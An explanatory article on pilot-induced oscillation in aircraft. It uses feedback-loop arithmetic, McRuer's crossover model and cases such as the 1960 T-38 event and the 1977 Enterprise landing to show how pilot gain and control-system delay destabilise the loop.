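# Pilot-Induced Oscillation: When Delayed Human Correction Destabilises a System

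## The pilot and the aircraft as one feedback loop

A pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) is a sustained or growing swing of an aircraft that arises from the pilot's efforts to control it. The nose pitches up and down, or the wings rock, and each correction contributes to the next swing. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a study NASA requested after a run of incidents in new aircraft, traces the problem back to the Wright brothers. The study's committee preferred the term aircraft-pilot coupling (APC), which does not presume that the pilot is to blame and covers any unwanted motion arising from the interaction between pilot and aircraft, whether or not it oscillates.

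One of the most closely studied cases took place on 26 January 1960 in an early version of the T-38, a supersonic jet trainer. The aircraft happened to be carrying instruments that recorded the whole event. The T-38 had a stability augmentation system, which senses the aircraft's motion and automatically moves the control surfaces to steady it. This system set up a small, rapid pitching motion while the force on the stick was zero. The pilot switched off the pitch augmenter and tried to steady the nose. A new oscillation developed at once, at 1.2 cycles per second (1.2 Hz). Within about one cycle, less than a second, it reached ±5 g, a load of five times the force of gravity in alternating directions, and then rose more gradually to ±8 g. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *This Trainer Can GO, GO, GO* put the T-38's structural load limit at "better than seven Gs". The aircraft recovered when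 the pilot stopped trying to correct the motion.

The recording comes close to a controlled comparison. With the augmenter on and no pilot, the aircraft oscillated slightly; with the pilot in and the augmenter off, it nearly broke up; once the pilot left as well, it settled. So whatever drove the loads to 8 g needed a pilot. This does not mean that the pilot flew badly, and a single recording cannot show why the combination was unstable. But it fits an observation that the National Research Council makes about aircraft in general: left to its own control system, an aircraft in flight is normally stable. (The T-38's augmenter was an exception, and a mild one next to what followed.)

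### The parts of the loop

Suppose the pilot sees that the nose is two degrees too low and pulls the stick. In an older aircraft, a mechanical linkage carries the movement towards the tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to a flight computer, which calculates how far the control surfaces should move. Either way, the command reaches an actuator, typically a hydraulic device strong enough to push a surface against the airstream. The actuator turns the control surface (on the T-38, the entire horizontal stabiliser), the changed airflow rotates the aircraft, and the nose comes up. The pilot now sees a new error through the windscreen, feels a different load in the seat and a different force in the hand, and moves the stick again.

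The pilot and the aircraft form a feedback loop. The pilot observes an error and makes a correction, and the result changes what the pilot observes next. Engineers therefore treat the two as a single system. They use the term "effective aircraft" for everything that responds to the pilot's control inputs, including the flight computer and actuators.

Most flying consists of practised, separate movements that a pilot makes without watching the result of each one before starting the next. The loop is tight only in tasks such as landing or refuelling from a tanker, where small errors matter and the pilot corrects continuously. According to the National Research Council, a PIO needs a tight loop.

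A pilot's gain is the size of the correction relative to the size of the error. A pilot who is anxious or approaching a runway moves the stick further than a relaxed pilot would to correct the same small error, and engineers say that this pilot's gain is high. The aircraft's gain is how much it responds to a given stick movement, which varies between aircraft. Stability depends on the product of the two gains, so a sensitive aircraft can destabilise the loop just as a high-gain pilot can.

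Effective time delay is the total lag, in seconds, between an error and the action that corrects it. The pilot's eyes, nerves and muscles all contribute to it, as do the computer and the actuator. Phase lag is that delay expressed as a fraction of one cycle of the oscillation, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. A delay of 0.2 seconds is only about 14 degrees of a slow swing at 0.2 Hz, but about 86 degrees at the T-38's 1.2 Hz. A delay too short to notice in gentle flying can therefore matter a great deal in a fast oscillation. Once the lag around the whole loop reaches 180 degrees, or half a cycle, a push meant to oppose the swing arrives when the swing has reversed, and adds to it.

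### Why stale information causes overshoot

A few lines of arithmetic show the effect with no aeronautics in them. Call the error x, and at every step subtract a fraction k of it. Here k is the gain. If the information is fresh, k = 1 removes the whole error in one step. Now let the correction depend on the error as it stood two steps earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−2)

If the error has been 1 for three steps running and k = 1, the sequence continues 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 3, 0, −4, −7. The first correction brings the error to zero. The next two respond to errors that no longer exist, and they push the error down to −2. By the time the overshoot registers, it is large, so the correction is also large and also goes on for too long. Each swing is nearly twice the size of the one before. Every correction has the right size and direction for the error that prompted it, but it comes two steps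 late.

With k = 0.3, the same delay does little harm. The error falls to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, overshoots zero to −0.26, rises back to about 0.06, and dies away.

With a delay of d steps, the error dies away if and only if 0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Matsunaga states this condition in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* and credits it to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976) and to Kuruklis.

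| Delay in steps | k must stay below | Length of one cycle at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 steps |

A two-step delay cuts the maximum stable gain by more than two thirds. At that limit, the error oscillates with a period of ten steps, as the last column shows, so the delay accounts for a fifth of a cycle, or 72 of the 180 degrees. The other 108 degrees come from the way corrections accumulate, since each one adjusts the existing error instead of resetting it. Together they make half a cycle, so the oscillation sustains itself.

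Gain margin is the factor by which gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. With k = 0.3 and two steps of delay, it is about 2. The National Research Council reports that pilots typically work with a gain margin of only about 1.5 in demanding tracking tasks. At that margin, a 50 per cent increase in gain, from a more urgent pilot or a more sensitive aircraft, brings the loop to the limit of stability.

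A pilot can anticipate, and so controls an aircraft much better than this rule does. Duane McRuer's crossover model (covered with the explanation from delay and gain) describes human control more closely. But in real aircraft, too, more lag leaves less usable gain. The National Research Council compares two configurations from a flight-test programme that were almost identical except for their phase lag at high frequencies. Test pilots rated each on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for the best handling to 10 for the worst. The configuration with little lag received 2, 2 and 3. The other received 8, 10 and 8, and pilots experienced several PIOs while flying it. Calculations also showed a difference in stability. A pilot steering by the pitch of the nose could tighten control of the first aircraft until the loop was oscillating at nearly 1 Hz before it lost stability, but only to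 about 0.56 Hz in the second. Three ratings per configuration is a small sample, though the gap is very wide and the aircraft differed in little else.

### What sets it off

A trigger is the event that tips a pilot and aircraft from steady control into oscillation. In the arithmetic above, it is the starting error. If x begins at 0, it stays at 0 whatever the value of k, so an unstable loop may show no oscillation until something disturbs it. Real air is never quite still, so a pilot would soon notice a loop that was unstable all the time. The more dangerous triggers therefore jolt the aircraft and also raise the gain, or add lag, in a loop that was stable a moment earlier.

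A pilot-induced oscillation can be triggered by turbulence, the threat of a collision, or an autopilot that disconnects and hands over an aircraft that is out of trim. Stress can also trigger one by raising the pilot's gain. The National Research Council mentions a pilot's seat that was loose, which altered the accelerations the pilot felt. *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory Volume I* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995) names the failed augmenter as the trigger in the T-38 case. Disconnecting it produced a major upset, a sudden uncommanded change of attitude, and the pilot closed the loop by trying to counter it.

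### Ordinary oscillations and severe ones

Most pilots have experienced a mild PIO. Test pilots call the smallest kind a bobble, in which the pilot's gain is briefly too high, the nose nods a few times, and the motion dies out. Somewhat larger oscillations are common while a pilot is getting used to an unfamiliar aircraft. In 7 of the 15 oscillation incidents during Saab's 1960 tests of its J-35 fighter, the pilot was flying the type for the first time. Letting go of the stick stops the oscillation because the aircraft is normally stable on its own, and practice prevents it in the long run.

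Severe PIOs are rare, but practice does not eliminate them, and they can happen to a pilot who knows both the aircraft and the task very well. They occur when the task suddenly requires more than the loop can deliver, often at a moment when the pilot cannot let go. The T-38 pilot could leave the loop and survive. A pilot who is a few feet above a runway, or has just put a refuelling probe into a tanker's basket, may have to keep some control of the aircraft while trying to recover, so the gain stays too high for as long as the emergency lasts. Severe PIOs almost always fall between 0.2 and 3 Hz, so a full cycle takes between a third of a second and five seconds, which leaves very little time to think. The National Research Council adds that in many severe cases pilots become locked into the behaviour that sustains the oscillation, while feeling completely disconnected from the aircraft.

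The council's report sorts PIOs into three categories, following a scheme that McRuer (1995), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, had proposed.

- Category I is linear: the aircraft's response stays in proportion to the pilot's command, and neither pilot nor aircraft changes its manner of responding during the event.
- Category II is rate- or position-limited: the control surfaces reach their top speed or the end of their travel, and the loop changes because they can no longer follow the command.
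- Category III involves a transition: the aircraft's dynamics or the pilot's way of controlling it shifts, so that the loop has one set of properties before the shift and another after it.

The category numbers do not indicate how dangerous an oscillation is. Category I includes both the harmless wobble of a first flight and some oscillations that could destroy an aircraft, and Klyde and colleagues note that severe cases occur in all three categories.

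The T-38 event is in Category III. The aircraft's mechanical controls had a bobweight effect: unbalanced masses in the linkage responded to the aircraft's acceleration and changed the forces at the stick. Klyde and colleagues describe the T-38 as having, in practice, two sets of dynamics, one with the bobweight in play and one without, depending on the size of the pilot's inputs. A pilot who had learned how the aircraft responded to small stick movements would therefore find that it responded differently to large ones, and at 1.2 Hz would have about 0.8 seconds per cycle to recognise the change.

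## The explanation from human delay and high gain

Pilots do better than the fixed rule in the arithmetic above because they notice how fast an error is growing and adjust to the aircraft they are flying. For a long time, this adaptability looked like an obstacle to any theory. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, recall that two British researchers, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, had thought piloted flight nearly impossible to treat mathematically, since a pilot would change methods with every new aircraft.

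Duane McRuer, a control engineer, worked with Krendel and others on the problem for decades. They argued that pilots change their methods, but in a regular way, so that pilot and aircraft together behave much the same from one aircraft to the next. If so, a gain and a delay are enough to determine when the pair will oscillate.

### How engineers measured the pilot

The evidence comes from tracking tasks. A person watches a spot on a screen and tries to hold it on a fixed line, using a small, stiff stick gripped between thumb and forefinger, while a random-looking signal keeps pushing the spot away. An analogue computer between the stick and the screen simulates the aircraft, and the experimenter can change how it responds. Engineers call the task compensatory because the person sees only the error and works to cancel it.

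In the simplest setting, a steady push on the stick moves the spot at a steady speed. Similarly, holding a car's steering wheel at a fixed angle changes the car's heading at a steady rate. In a harder setting, a steady push makes the spot accelerate, as a spacecraft's attitude does when its damper is off. McRuer and Krendel recorded a professional instructor pilot in five settings and compared the stick's movements with the error on the screen.

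| Effect of a steady push on the stick | What the pilot responded to | Pilot's delay |
|---|---|---|
| The spot moves at a steady speed | The error | 0.14 s |
| The spot takes a moment to reach a steady speed | The error and its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| The spot keeps accelerating | The error's rate of change | 0.43 s |
| The spot also tends to run away by itself | The error | 0.07 s |
| The spot runs away and is slow to respond | The error and its rate of change | 0.20 s |

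With steady-speed control, the trace of the pilot's stick movements looked like a scaled copy of the error trace, delayed by 0.14 seconds. With accelerating control, the two traces hardly resembled each other until McRuer and Krendel allowed for the pilot's response to how fast the error was changing. They estimated the delay in each case by sliding one trace over the other until the two matched, a rough method applied to a single person. More formal measurements gave average delays of 0.18 seconds for steady-speed control and 0.33 seconds for accelerating control. The exact figures differ between the two methods, but both show a longer delay with accelerating control.

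A pilot's reaction time varies. Anticipating an error takes longer than reacting to it, and a sluggish aircraft forces the pilot to anticipate. The aircraft's design therefore causes part of what looks like human delay.

The model of the pilot that came out of this work has four main parts:

pilot = Kp · (TL·s + 1)/(TI·s + 1) · e^(−τs)

Here, multiplying a signal by s gives its rate of change, and dividing by s adds it up over time. Kp is the pilot's gain. TL is the lead, which sets how much weight the pilot gives to the speed of the error. TI is the lag, which sets how much the pilot smooths the error before acting on it. The last factor delays the response by τ seconds, where τ is the effective delay of the pilot's eyes, nerves and muscles. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (Ivancevic and Jovanovic, 2009) gives a longer version with a separate term for the slowness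 of the hand and arm. These formulas always leave out some small, random-looking stick movements, which engineers call the remnant.

A different test isolates the delay. The computer makes the spot run away from the line, and the experimenter gradually increases its speed until the person loses control. Near that point, the person has almost no freedom in how to respond, and whether the spot stays on the screen depends only on the delay. Laboratories have used this "critical task" to study the effects of heat, noise, alcohol and fatigue.

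Most of this evidence comes from well-trained, highly motivated people who gave a single task their full attention. McRuer and Krendel accept that their figures are close to the best a pilot can do, and that ordinary flying would involve lower gains and longer delays.

### The crossover model and its limit

When McRuer and Krendel multiplied the pilot's formula by the formula for the simulated aircraft, the settings gave nearly the same result:

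pilot × aircraft ≈ ωc·e^(−τs)/s

With steady-speed control, the simulated aircraft already supplies the division by s, and the pilot adds only gain and delay. With accelerating control, the aircraft divides by s twice, and the pilot's lead cancels one of the two. If the spot simply follows the position of the stick, the aircraft supplies no division at all, and the pilot provides it by acting on the accumulated error. (The runaway settings fit the same form at frequencies well above the rate at which the spot runs away.)

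Pilot and aircraft together push the error towards zero at a speed proportional to what the error was τ seconds ago. The delay τ now includes the aircraft's lags as well as the pilot's. The crossover frequency ωc is their joint gain, measured in radians per second (1 Hz is about 6.3 rad/s). The loop corrects most of a disturbance that is much slower than ωc and very little of one that is much faster. The model holds only near ωc, but the loop's stability depends on its behaviour there.

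With no outside disturbance, the error e obeys

de/dt = −ωc·e(t − τ)

This is the continuous counterpart of the step-by-step rule in the previous section. To find the limit of stability, suppose that the error swings steadily, neither growing nor dying away, so that e = cos(ωt). The left side becomes −ω·sin(ωt), and the right side becomes −ωc·cos(ωt − ωτ). The two sides match if the delay shifts the cosine by exactly a quarter of a cycle, which turns it into a sine, and if ω equals ωc. A quarter of a cycle is π/2 radians, so the limit is

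ωc·τ = π/2

A disturbance dies away below this value and grows above it. At the limit, one cycle lasts 2π/ωc, or 4τ, and the delay and the accumulation of corrections each supply half of the lag that sustains the swing.

A worked example in the National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) starts with an aircraft that handles very well. The effective delay of pilot and aircraft together is about 0.3 seconds, of which the aircraft contributes about 0.1. The limit is then π/0.6, or 5.2 rad/s, and a swing at the limit lasts 1.2 seconds. A pilot with the gain margin of 1.5 that the council reports for demanding tasks works at 3.5 rad/s. At that frequency, the delay takes up 60 of the 90 degrees available to it, which leaves 30. Engineers call this remainder the phase margin. An extra delay of 0.15 seconds would use it up. (The council assumes a slightly smaller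 phase margin, 25 degrees, and arrives at 0.12 seconds.)

Solving the equation for a few combinations gives a sense of how quickly matters change around the limit.

| Joint gain ωc | Delay τ | Length of one cycle | Each peak compared with the one a cycle earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 rad/s | 0.30 s | 1.4 s | About a quarter of the size |
| 5.2 rad/s | 0.30 s | 1.2 s | The same size |
| 6.3 rad/s | 0.30 s | 1.1 s | About 1.6 times the size |
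| 3.5 rad/s | 0.45 s | 1.8 s | The same size |

At the normal working point, a disturbance almost disappears within two cycles, so the aircraft would seem stable. The swing grows more than tenfold in six seconds if the gain is 20 per cent above the limit.

Stability in this model depends only on the product of gain and delay, so a rise of about 22 per cent in each uses up a margin of 1.5. The classical account is at its strongest here because it requires no gross failure, only a pilot who acts slightly more urgently and an aircraft that responds slightly more slowly.

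The laboratory averages give a rough check on the margin. With accelerating control, pilots had a crossover frequency of 3.25 rad/s and a delay of 0.33 seconds, which gives a gain margin of 1.46 and a phase margin of about 29 degrees. With steady-speed control, they had a crossover frequency of 4.75 rad/s and a delay of 0.18 seconds, which gives larger margins of 1.84 and 41 degrees. These figures omit a small extra lag that McRuer and Krendel found at low frequencies, so the true margins were probably slightly smaller.

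A person chasing fast disturbances tenses the arm muscles, which shortens the delay. In these experiments, as the disturbances slowed, the delay lengthened while the gain stayed almost the same, and the phase margin shrank towards zero. McRuer and Krendel connect this shrinking margin with the common observation that small signals keep circulating around the loop for as long as a person is actively in control, even without an outside disturbance.

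### Why demanding tasks raise the gain

Ivancevic and Jovanovic explain that a loop with low gain approaches its target slowly and feels sluggish. A pilot chooses a gain that balances sluggishness against overshoot, and uses a higher gain when the task requires precision.

McRuer and Krendel put a number on the benefit of higher gain. When disturbances are slow compared with ωc, the typical error is inversely proportional to ωc. The exact relation, which they call the "1/3 law", is

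(mean squared error)/(mean squared disturbance) ≈ (1/3)·(ωi/ωc)²

where ωi is the highest frequency in the disturbance. To make the typical error a third smaller, a pilot has to raise the gain by 50 per cent. With a margin of 1.5, that is the whole margin. The law also stops holding near the limit, because the loop starts to ring and the error grows again, so the pilot who goes after that last improvement gets an oscillation in its place.

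Pilots raise their gain when landing, refuelling or tracking a target because these tasks call for small errors. A second family of models treats the choice of gain as an optimisation problem. Ivancevic and Jovanovic describe a pilot who minimises a weighted sum of squared error, squared control movement and squared control speed. In these terms, the weight on error increases as the pilot approaches the runway.

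A refuelling test described in the National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) shows how abruptly a pilot's gain can rise. A US test team was flying an F-14 fighter on a backup control system that moved the stabiliser at 10 degrees per second instead of the usual 35. The team expected trouble, so it approached the tanker in stages. The aircraft handled well until it was about 5 feet from the basket, the funnel at the end of the tanker's fuel hose. As soon as the probe made contact, the F-14 began to oscillate in pitch. The motion became violent, and by the time the probe came loose the aircraft was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees.

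A later flight produced a similar event and better data. In the seconds before contact, the pilot's fore-and-aft stick movements tripled in size. The testers traced the change to the pilot's point of reference. The pilot had been holding position relative to the tanker's fuselage, which required precision only to within feet, but in the last two or three feet switched to the basket, which required precision to within inches.

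Larger errors would also have produced larger stick movements, so a threefold rise in movement implies a somewhat smaller rise in gain. The slow stabiliser was another cause, and the test cannot separate its effect from that of the gain. But the test does show why the careful approach had failed to reveal the danger, since each stage had tested the aircraft at a lower gain than the final task would involve.

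Stress raises a pilot's gain even when the task does not change. The National Research Council describes a surge of adrenaline in response to an outside threat, and "tunneling", in which a pilot concentrates on one cue, ignores the others, and briefly over-controls it. The mechanism is plausible, but the council gives no measurement of how much gain stress adds. A pilot under stress may also control the wrong quantity. Novice helicopter pilots often try to hover by correcting their position directly, when they should adjust the helicopter's tilt and let the position follow. Position responds to the stick much later than tilt does, so this mistake adds lag.

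Some evidence, however, suggests that load does not automatically raise a person's gain. In the tracking experiments, people lowered their gain when the spot moved too fast to follow. McRuer and Krendel's calculations explain why, since beyond a certain speed, chasing the spot makes the error larger. Pilots also offset a change in the aircraft's sensitivity with an opposite change in their own gain, once they have had time to adjust. The classical account therefore has to explain why the pilot does not lower their gain, for example because the runway is a few feet below or there is too little time to notice what is wrong.

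### A pilot in time with the swing

Researchers used random-looking signals in the tracking experiments because people who find a pattern in a signal begin to predict it instead of merely reacting to it, and the experiment then no longer measures compensatory behaviour. A fully developed PIO is close to a sine wave, which is easy to predict. After a few swings, a pilot may therefore move the stick in time with the aircraft, just as a person clapping to a steady beat is not a fifth of a second late on every clap. Engineers call this synchronous behaviour. The pilot then acts as a pure gain, with almost no delay.

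If the pilot adds no lag, the aircraft has to supply the whole half cycle of lag, which is a serious problem for any explanation based on reaction time.

The National Research Council's calculations show that an aircraft can supply the destabilising lag itself. The council worked out the limits of stability for the two configurations compared in the previous section, assuming a synchronous pilot, who responds without delay. The configuration with more lag still lost stability at a much lower frequency. Its phase delay, a standard measure of the aircraft's own lag, was 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.054 seconds for the other. On a separate scale for PIO tendency, pilots rated the configuration with more lag 4, 4 and 4 and the other 1, 1 and 1. The council calls excessive lag "the most profoundly important single factor" in linear oscillations.

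The two kinds of behaviour should also appear in flight records as oscillations at different frequencies. An oscillation settles at the frequency where the lag around the loop reaches half a cycle. If the pilot contributes less lag, that frequency is higher. The council's table of typical PIO frequencies, taken from McRuer, fits this expectation.

| Pilot's behaviour | Typical PIO frequency | Total delay the crossover model would require |
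|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | 2 to 5 rad/s (0.3 to 0.8 Hz) | 0.79 to 0.31 s |
| Synchronous | 4 to 10 rad/s (0.6 to 1.5 Hz) | 0.39 to 0.16 s |

The last column applies the rule that one cycle lasts 4τ. For the compensatory band, the results are believable as the sum of a human delay and an aircraft's lags. At the top of the synchronous band, the total would have to be 0.16 seconds, less than the average delay of the pilot alone in the easier tracking task. An ordinary reacting pilot could hardly sustain such an oscillation. (Faster oscillations than these also occur, up to about 3 Hz, when the muscles of the arm or the bending of the airframe become part of the loop.)

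The T-38 oscillated at 1.2 Hz, or 7.5 rad/s, which is well inside the synchronous band and outside the compensatory one. By the 4τ rule, pilot and aircraft together would have had a delay of only 0.21 seconds. This is just possible for a very quick pilot in an aircraft with almost no lag, but a pilot moving in time with the swing is the simpler explanation. The T-38's bobweight complicates the analysis because it changed the stick forces as the aircraft moved. Other cases are harder to classify because the two bands overlap between 4 and 5 rad/s. The YF-22 that crashed in 1992, for example, oscillated at 4.2 rad/s. Frequency also depends on the aircraft, so it is not enough to identify the pilot's behaviour.

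Reaction time still matters at the start. In the council's view, a pilot may begin in the compensatory mode and switch to the synchronous one as the oscillation develops. Until the swing becomes regular, the pilot has nothing to synchronise with and can only react, so the full human delay is present in the loop. In the worked example, this delay makes up about 0.2 of the 0.3 seconds and is the main reason the loop starts with so little margin. Once the swing is regular, the pilot's gain and the aircraft's lag can sustain it even without slow reactions.

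Reaction time is therefore a poor explanation of why one aircraft oscillates and another does not. Human delay is present in every cockpit, including those of aircraft that never give trouble. Aircraft differ in their own lag, and in how much extra anticipation that lag demands of the pilot. McRuer's 1995 survey does not rest on reaction time either. Its list of the sources of severe PIOs includes excessive lag and unsuitable gain in the aircraft, the great variety of ways in which pilots respond, and sudden transitions in the aircraft or in the pilot's behaviour. This evidence mostly rules out slow pilot reactions as the explanation, but not high gain in a loop with too much lag.

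### Pilots who are still adapting

The crossover model describes a pilot who has already adapted to an aircraft, but many severe oscillations begin when something has just changed. Klyde and colleagues attribute the difficulty of predicting PIOs to the pilot's adaptability. Newer models are meant to describe the adaptation itself.

In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) use the crossover model as a target for a simulated pilot that is not given the aircraft's dynamics. The simulated pilot continually compares the aircraft's motion with the motion that the crossover model would have produced, and uses the difference to adjust its responses. It also stores its commands from the last τ seconds, which have not yet taken effect, and uses them to predict where the aircraft will be when the next command arrives. The rule in the previous section did not store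 its past commands, so it kept correcting errors that those commands had already addressed.

Tohidi and Yildiz prove that the difference between the aircraft's motion and the target shrinks to zero if the delay is below some maximum. The proof assumes that the delay is constant and known, and it shows that a maximum exists without giving a figure that an engineer could use for a particular aircraft. Tohidi and Yildiz also tested the model against data from people using a joystick and a monitor.

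Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, study a harder case, in which the flight computer also adapts. Adaptive controllers can cope with damage and faults, but they remain uncommon in piloted aircraft, partly because they interacted badly with pilots in several flight tests. The simulated pilot knows the normal aircraft but not what has gone wrong with it, and the stick has a limited range of travel. The guarantee is weaker than in the earlier model, because the errors stay within bounds and shrink to a certain size, but not necessarily to zero. It again holds only for delays up to some maximum.

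Prediction and learning therefore make the simulated pilot more capable without removing the limit on delay. The simulated pilot also needs time to learn how the aircraft now behaves. Both proofs concern the loop's eventual behaviour, but a severe PIO can cause damage long before the loop settles. The T-38 went from a minor disturbance to 5 g in less than a second, hardly long enough for a pilot to see the result of one correction, let alone learn from several.

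## The Space Shuttle landing of 1977 and the tests that varied the delay

After a prototype Space Shuttle orbiter oscillated on landing in October 1977, NASA engineers spent several years reproducing the problem in simulators and other aircraft. In some tests they added or removed delay without changing the rest of the system. These tests came closer to an experiment than the T-38 flight, which nobody could repeat with only one thing changed.

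### The fifth flight of Enterprise

Enterprise was an orbiter built only for gliding tests. A modified Boeing 747 carried it on its back and released it above Edwards Air Force Base in California, and two pilots glided it to the ground. It had no engines, so the pilots had only one attempt at each landing. Its fly-by-wire system carried commands from the pilot's hand controller to the elevons, the large flaps on the trailing edge of the wing that control both pitch and roll.

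The first four flights landed on a dry lakebed with miles of room. Pilots liked how the orbiter handled in pitch. *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the Approach and Landing* (Smith, 1981) gives a rating of about 2 on the Cooper-Harper scale.

The fifth flight, on 26 October 1977, was harder in several ways. Fred Haise and Gordon Fullerton had to touch down at a chosen spot on a concrete runway. They had previously flown the orbiter only with a cone over its tail that smoothed the airflow. The orbiter glided about 7.5 feet forward for every foot it sank with the cone on, but only 4.7 feet without it. Iliff and Peebles (2004) add in *From Runway to Orbit*, the memoir of an engineer who analysed the flights, that Prince Charles was watching near the runway with a large crowd and much of the press. Haise had perhaps a minute and a half between release and touchdown.

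The orbiter came in high and fast. *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays on the Occurrence* (Riley and Miller, 1980) describes Haise using the speed brakes and pitch control together to reach the landing spot. For the last eight seconds before touchdown, the nose pitched up and down as he tried to control the rate of descent. The elevons were moving as fast as the computers allowed, and the software gave pitch commands priority over roll commands. When Haise also needed roll, the system ignored some of his commands, for nearly 0.8 seconds by Riley and Miller's account, and he responded with very large ones.

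*Analyses of Shuttle Orbiter Approach and Landing Conditions* (Teper, DiMarco and colleagues, 1981) reproduces the official account, in which the orbiter touched down softly with its wings level, then skipped back into the air and rolled to the right. (Riley and Miller say one wheel touched first, and Iliff remembers a harder landing.) The orbiter then oscillated in roll for four seconds. Haise briefly stopped moving the controller in roll, and the motion died away quickly, just before the wheels touched again six seconds after the first touchdown. The orbiter then came to a normal stop.

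Iliff's explanation is that Haise realised he was causing the motion and more or less let go of the controls. This probably applies to the roll rather than the pitch, since the official test reports, as cited by Teper and colleagues, indicate that the pilot was unaware of any control problem in pitch.

The onboard recordings show that during the pitch oscillation Haise moved his hand controller through more than 20 degrees from peak to peak, at about 0.5 Hz, or 3 to 3.5 rad/s. The elevons travelled about 15 degrees from peak to peak and reached their maximum rate of 20 degrees per second. The pitch rate varied over a range of 7 degrees per second. Smith describes the oscillation as neutrally stable, which means that the pilot and orbiter together were at the limit of stability during those seconds.

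The spot landing and the royal visitor do not seem to explain all of the trouble on the fifth flight. Teper and colleagues also found pitch oscillations just before touchdown in the data from the fourth flight, which a different crew had landed on the lakebed. Those oscillations were smaller and shorter, and other NASA reports describe that landing as free of trouble. The orbiter seems to have been close to instability under pilot control already, and the conditions of the fifth landing made it unstable.

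### How much delay the orbiter had

NASA's reports give several figures for the delay, mainly because they measure different things.

| Source | What the figure covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Iliff and Peebles | The digital system, from sensing the orbiter's motion to commanding the elevons | 0.20 to 0.25 s |
| Powers | The pilot's input to the orbiter's response | About 0.235 s |
| Teper and colleagues | The single delay that best fits the computed pitch response | 0.264 s |
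| Smith | An upper estimate for the pitch-control loop, taken from the official test report | 0.38 s |

A quarter of a second is a reasonable working value for the delay. Powers, in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities*, attributes the delay to the actuators, to the time the computers spent sampling and calculating, and to filters that smoothed the signals and kept the control system from exciting vibrations in the structure. The computers read the hand controller 12.5 times a second, so up to 0.08 seconds could pass before they registered a movement.

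Teper and colleagues compared the orbiter with the YF-12, a large supersonic aircraft that had flown the same kind of approach and landing without problems. After correcting for stick sensitivity, they found that the two aircraft pitched by nearly the same amount at frequencies up to about 5 rad/s. But the YF-12's delay was only 0.093 seconds, and at 4 rad/s the orbiter lagged the pilot's hand by about 50 degrees of phase more than the YF-12 did.

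The orbiter's shape made the delay worse for anyone trying to control height. Raising the nose requires deflecting the elevons upwards, which reduces the wing's lift before the orbiter rotates. A pilot who pulls back to descend more slowly therefore first makes the orbiter sink faster. The cockpit was close to the point about which the orbiter rotates, so the pilot felt little of this. According to Powers, about half a second passed before a pilot could detect any motion. Iliff recalls that NASA's engineers took months to work out what had happened, and he thought it unrealistic to expect a pilot to do so during the landing.

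### Whether the frequency fits

In the crossover model, one cycle at the stability limit lasts four times the total delay, so a swing at 3 to 3.5 rad/s implies a total delay of about 0.45 to 0.52 seconds. Subtracting the orbiter's 0.264 seconds leaves 0.19 to 0.26 seconds for the pilot, which is well within the range that McRuer and Krendel measured in their tracking experiments.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule assumes a reacting pilot who anticipates just enough to cancel the orbiter's sluggishness. A synchronous pilot, moving the controller in time with the swing, would leave the whole half cycle of lag to the orbiter. Teper and colleagues' fitted formula for its pitch response is proportional to

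e^(−0.264s) / [s·(s/3.5 + 1)]

and the lag in this expression reaches 180 degrees at about 3.2 rad/s, or 0.5 Hz. Smith's fuller model of the control system, also with a pilot who adds no lag, gives about 3.5 rad/s. A reacting pilot and a synchronous one would have produced practically the same oscillation, so its frequency cannot tell us which kind of pilot Haise was at that moment.

The rule is also only approximate here because it leaves out the extra lag that appears when the elevons reach their top speed, and because it treats the task as a single loop. A pilot who is landing controls both pitch and height, adjusting the pitch to correct the height. The flight data contain signs of both loops, since Teper and colleagues found a slower oscillation in altitude, at 1.9 rad/s, alongside the one in pitch at 3.4 rad/s.

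They calculated which combinations of gain kept both loops stable. A pilot who wants to control height more tightly must also control pitch more tightly, and as both gains rise, the range of stable combinations narrows to a point. Near that point, the height gain could vary by only about 15 per cent before one of the loops became unstable. In the earlier one-loop calculation, reducing the gain far enough always restores stability, but here it may not. Relaxing only the height correction makes the pitch loop unstable, and relaxing only the pitch correction makes the height loop unstable, so the pilot has to reduce both together. Letting go of the controller does this, but the pilot is then not controlling the landing.

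The analysis closely reproduced both observed frequencies, which supports it. However, its authors knew those frequencies beforehand, and they took the pilot's characteristics from earlier experiments rather than from measurements of Haise.

### Adding delay in a simulator

Riley and Miller ran the most direct test of delay, using a cockpit on a moving base at NASA's Langley Research Center. They removed almost all the delay from a mathematical model of the orbiter, then added delay back immediately after the hand controller, in both pitch and roll.

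Five people flew the simulator: two astronauts, two research pilots and a simulation engineer. One had flown the real orbiter in the landing tests. They followed a target aircraft for 60 seconds instead of landing, and tried to keep cross hairs on its tail pipe. The target changed height slowly while the distance to it shrank from 600 to 300 feet, so it grew larger in the sights. Riley and Miller hoped this would raise the pilot's gain, as the approaching runway does. Each person flew six runs at each of five added delays, from zero to half a second, and three also flew with a delay of 0.625 seconds. The order of the delays followed a balanced design, so practice and fatigue should not have favoured any one delay.

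| Added delay | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | No oscillations; overall handling ratings of 3 |
| 0.125 s | No oscillations in the basic task, though everyone could detect a delay |
| 0.25 s | Oscillations began; ratings of 4.5 to 6 |
| More than 0.25 s | Oscillations generally became more frequent, and tracking and ratings worsened |

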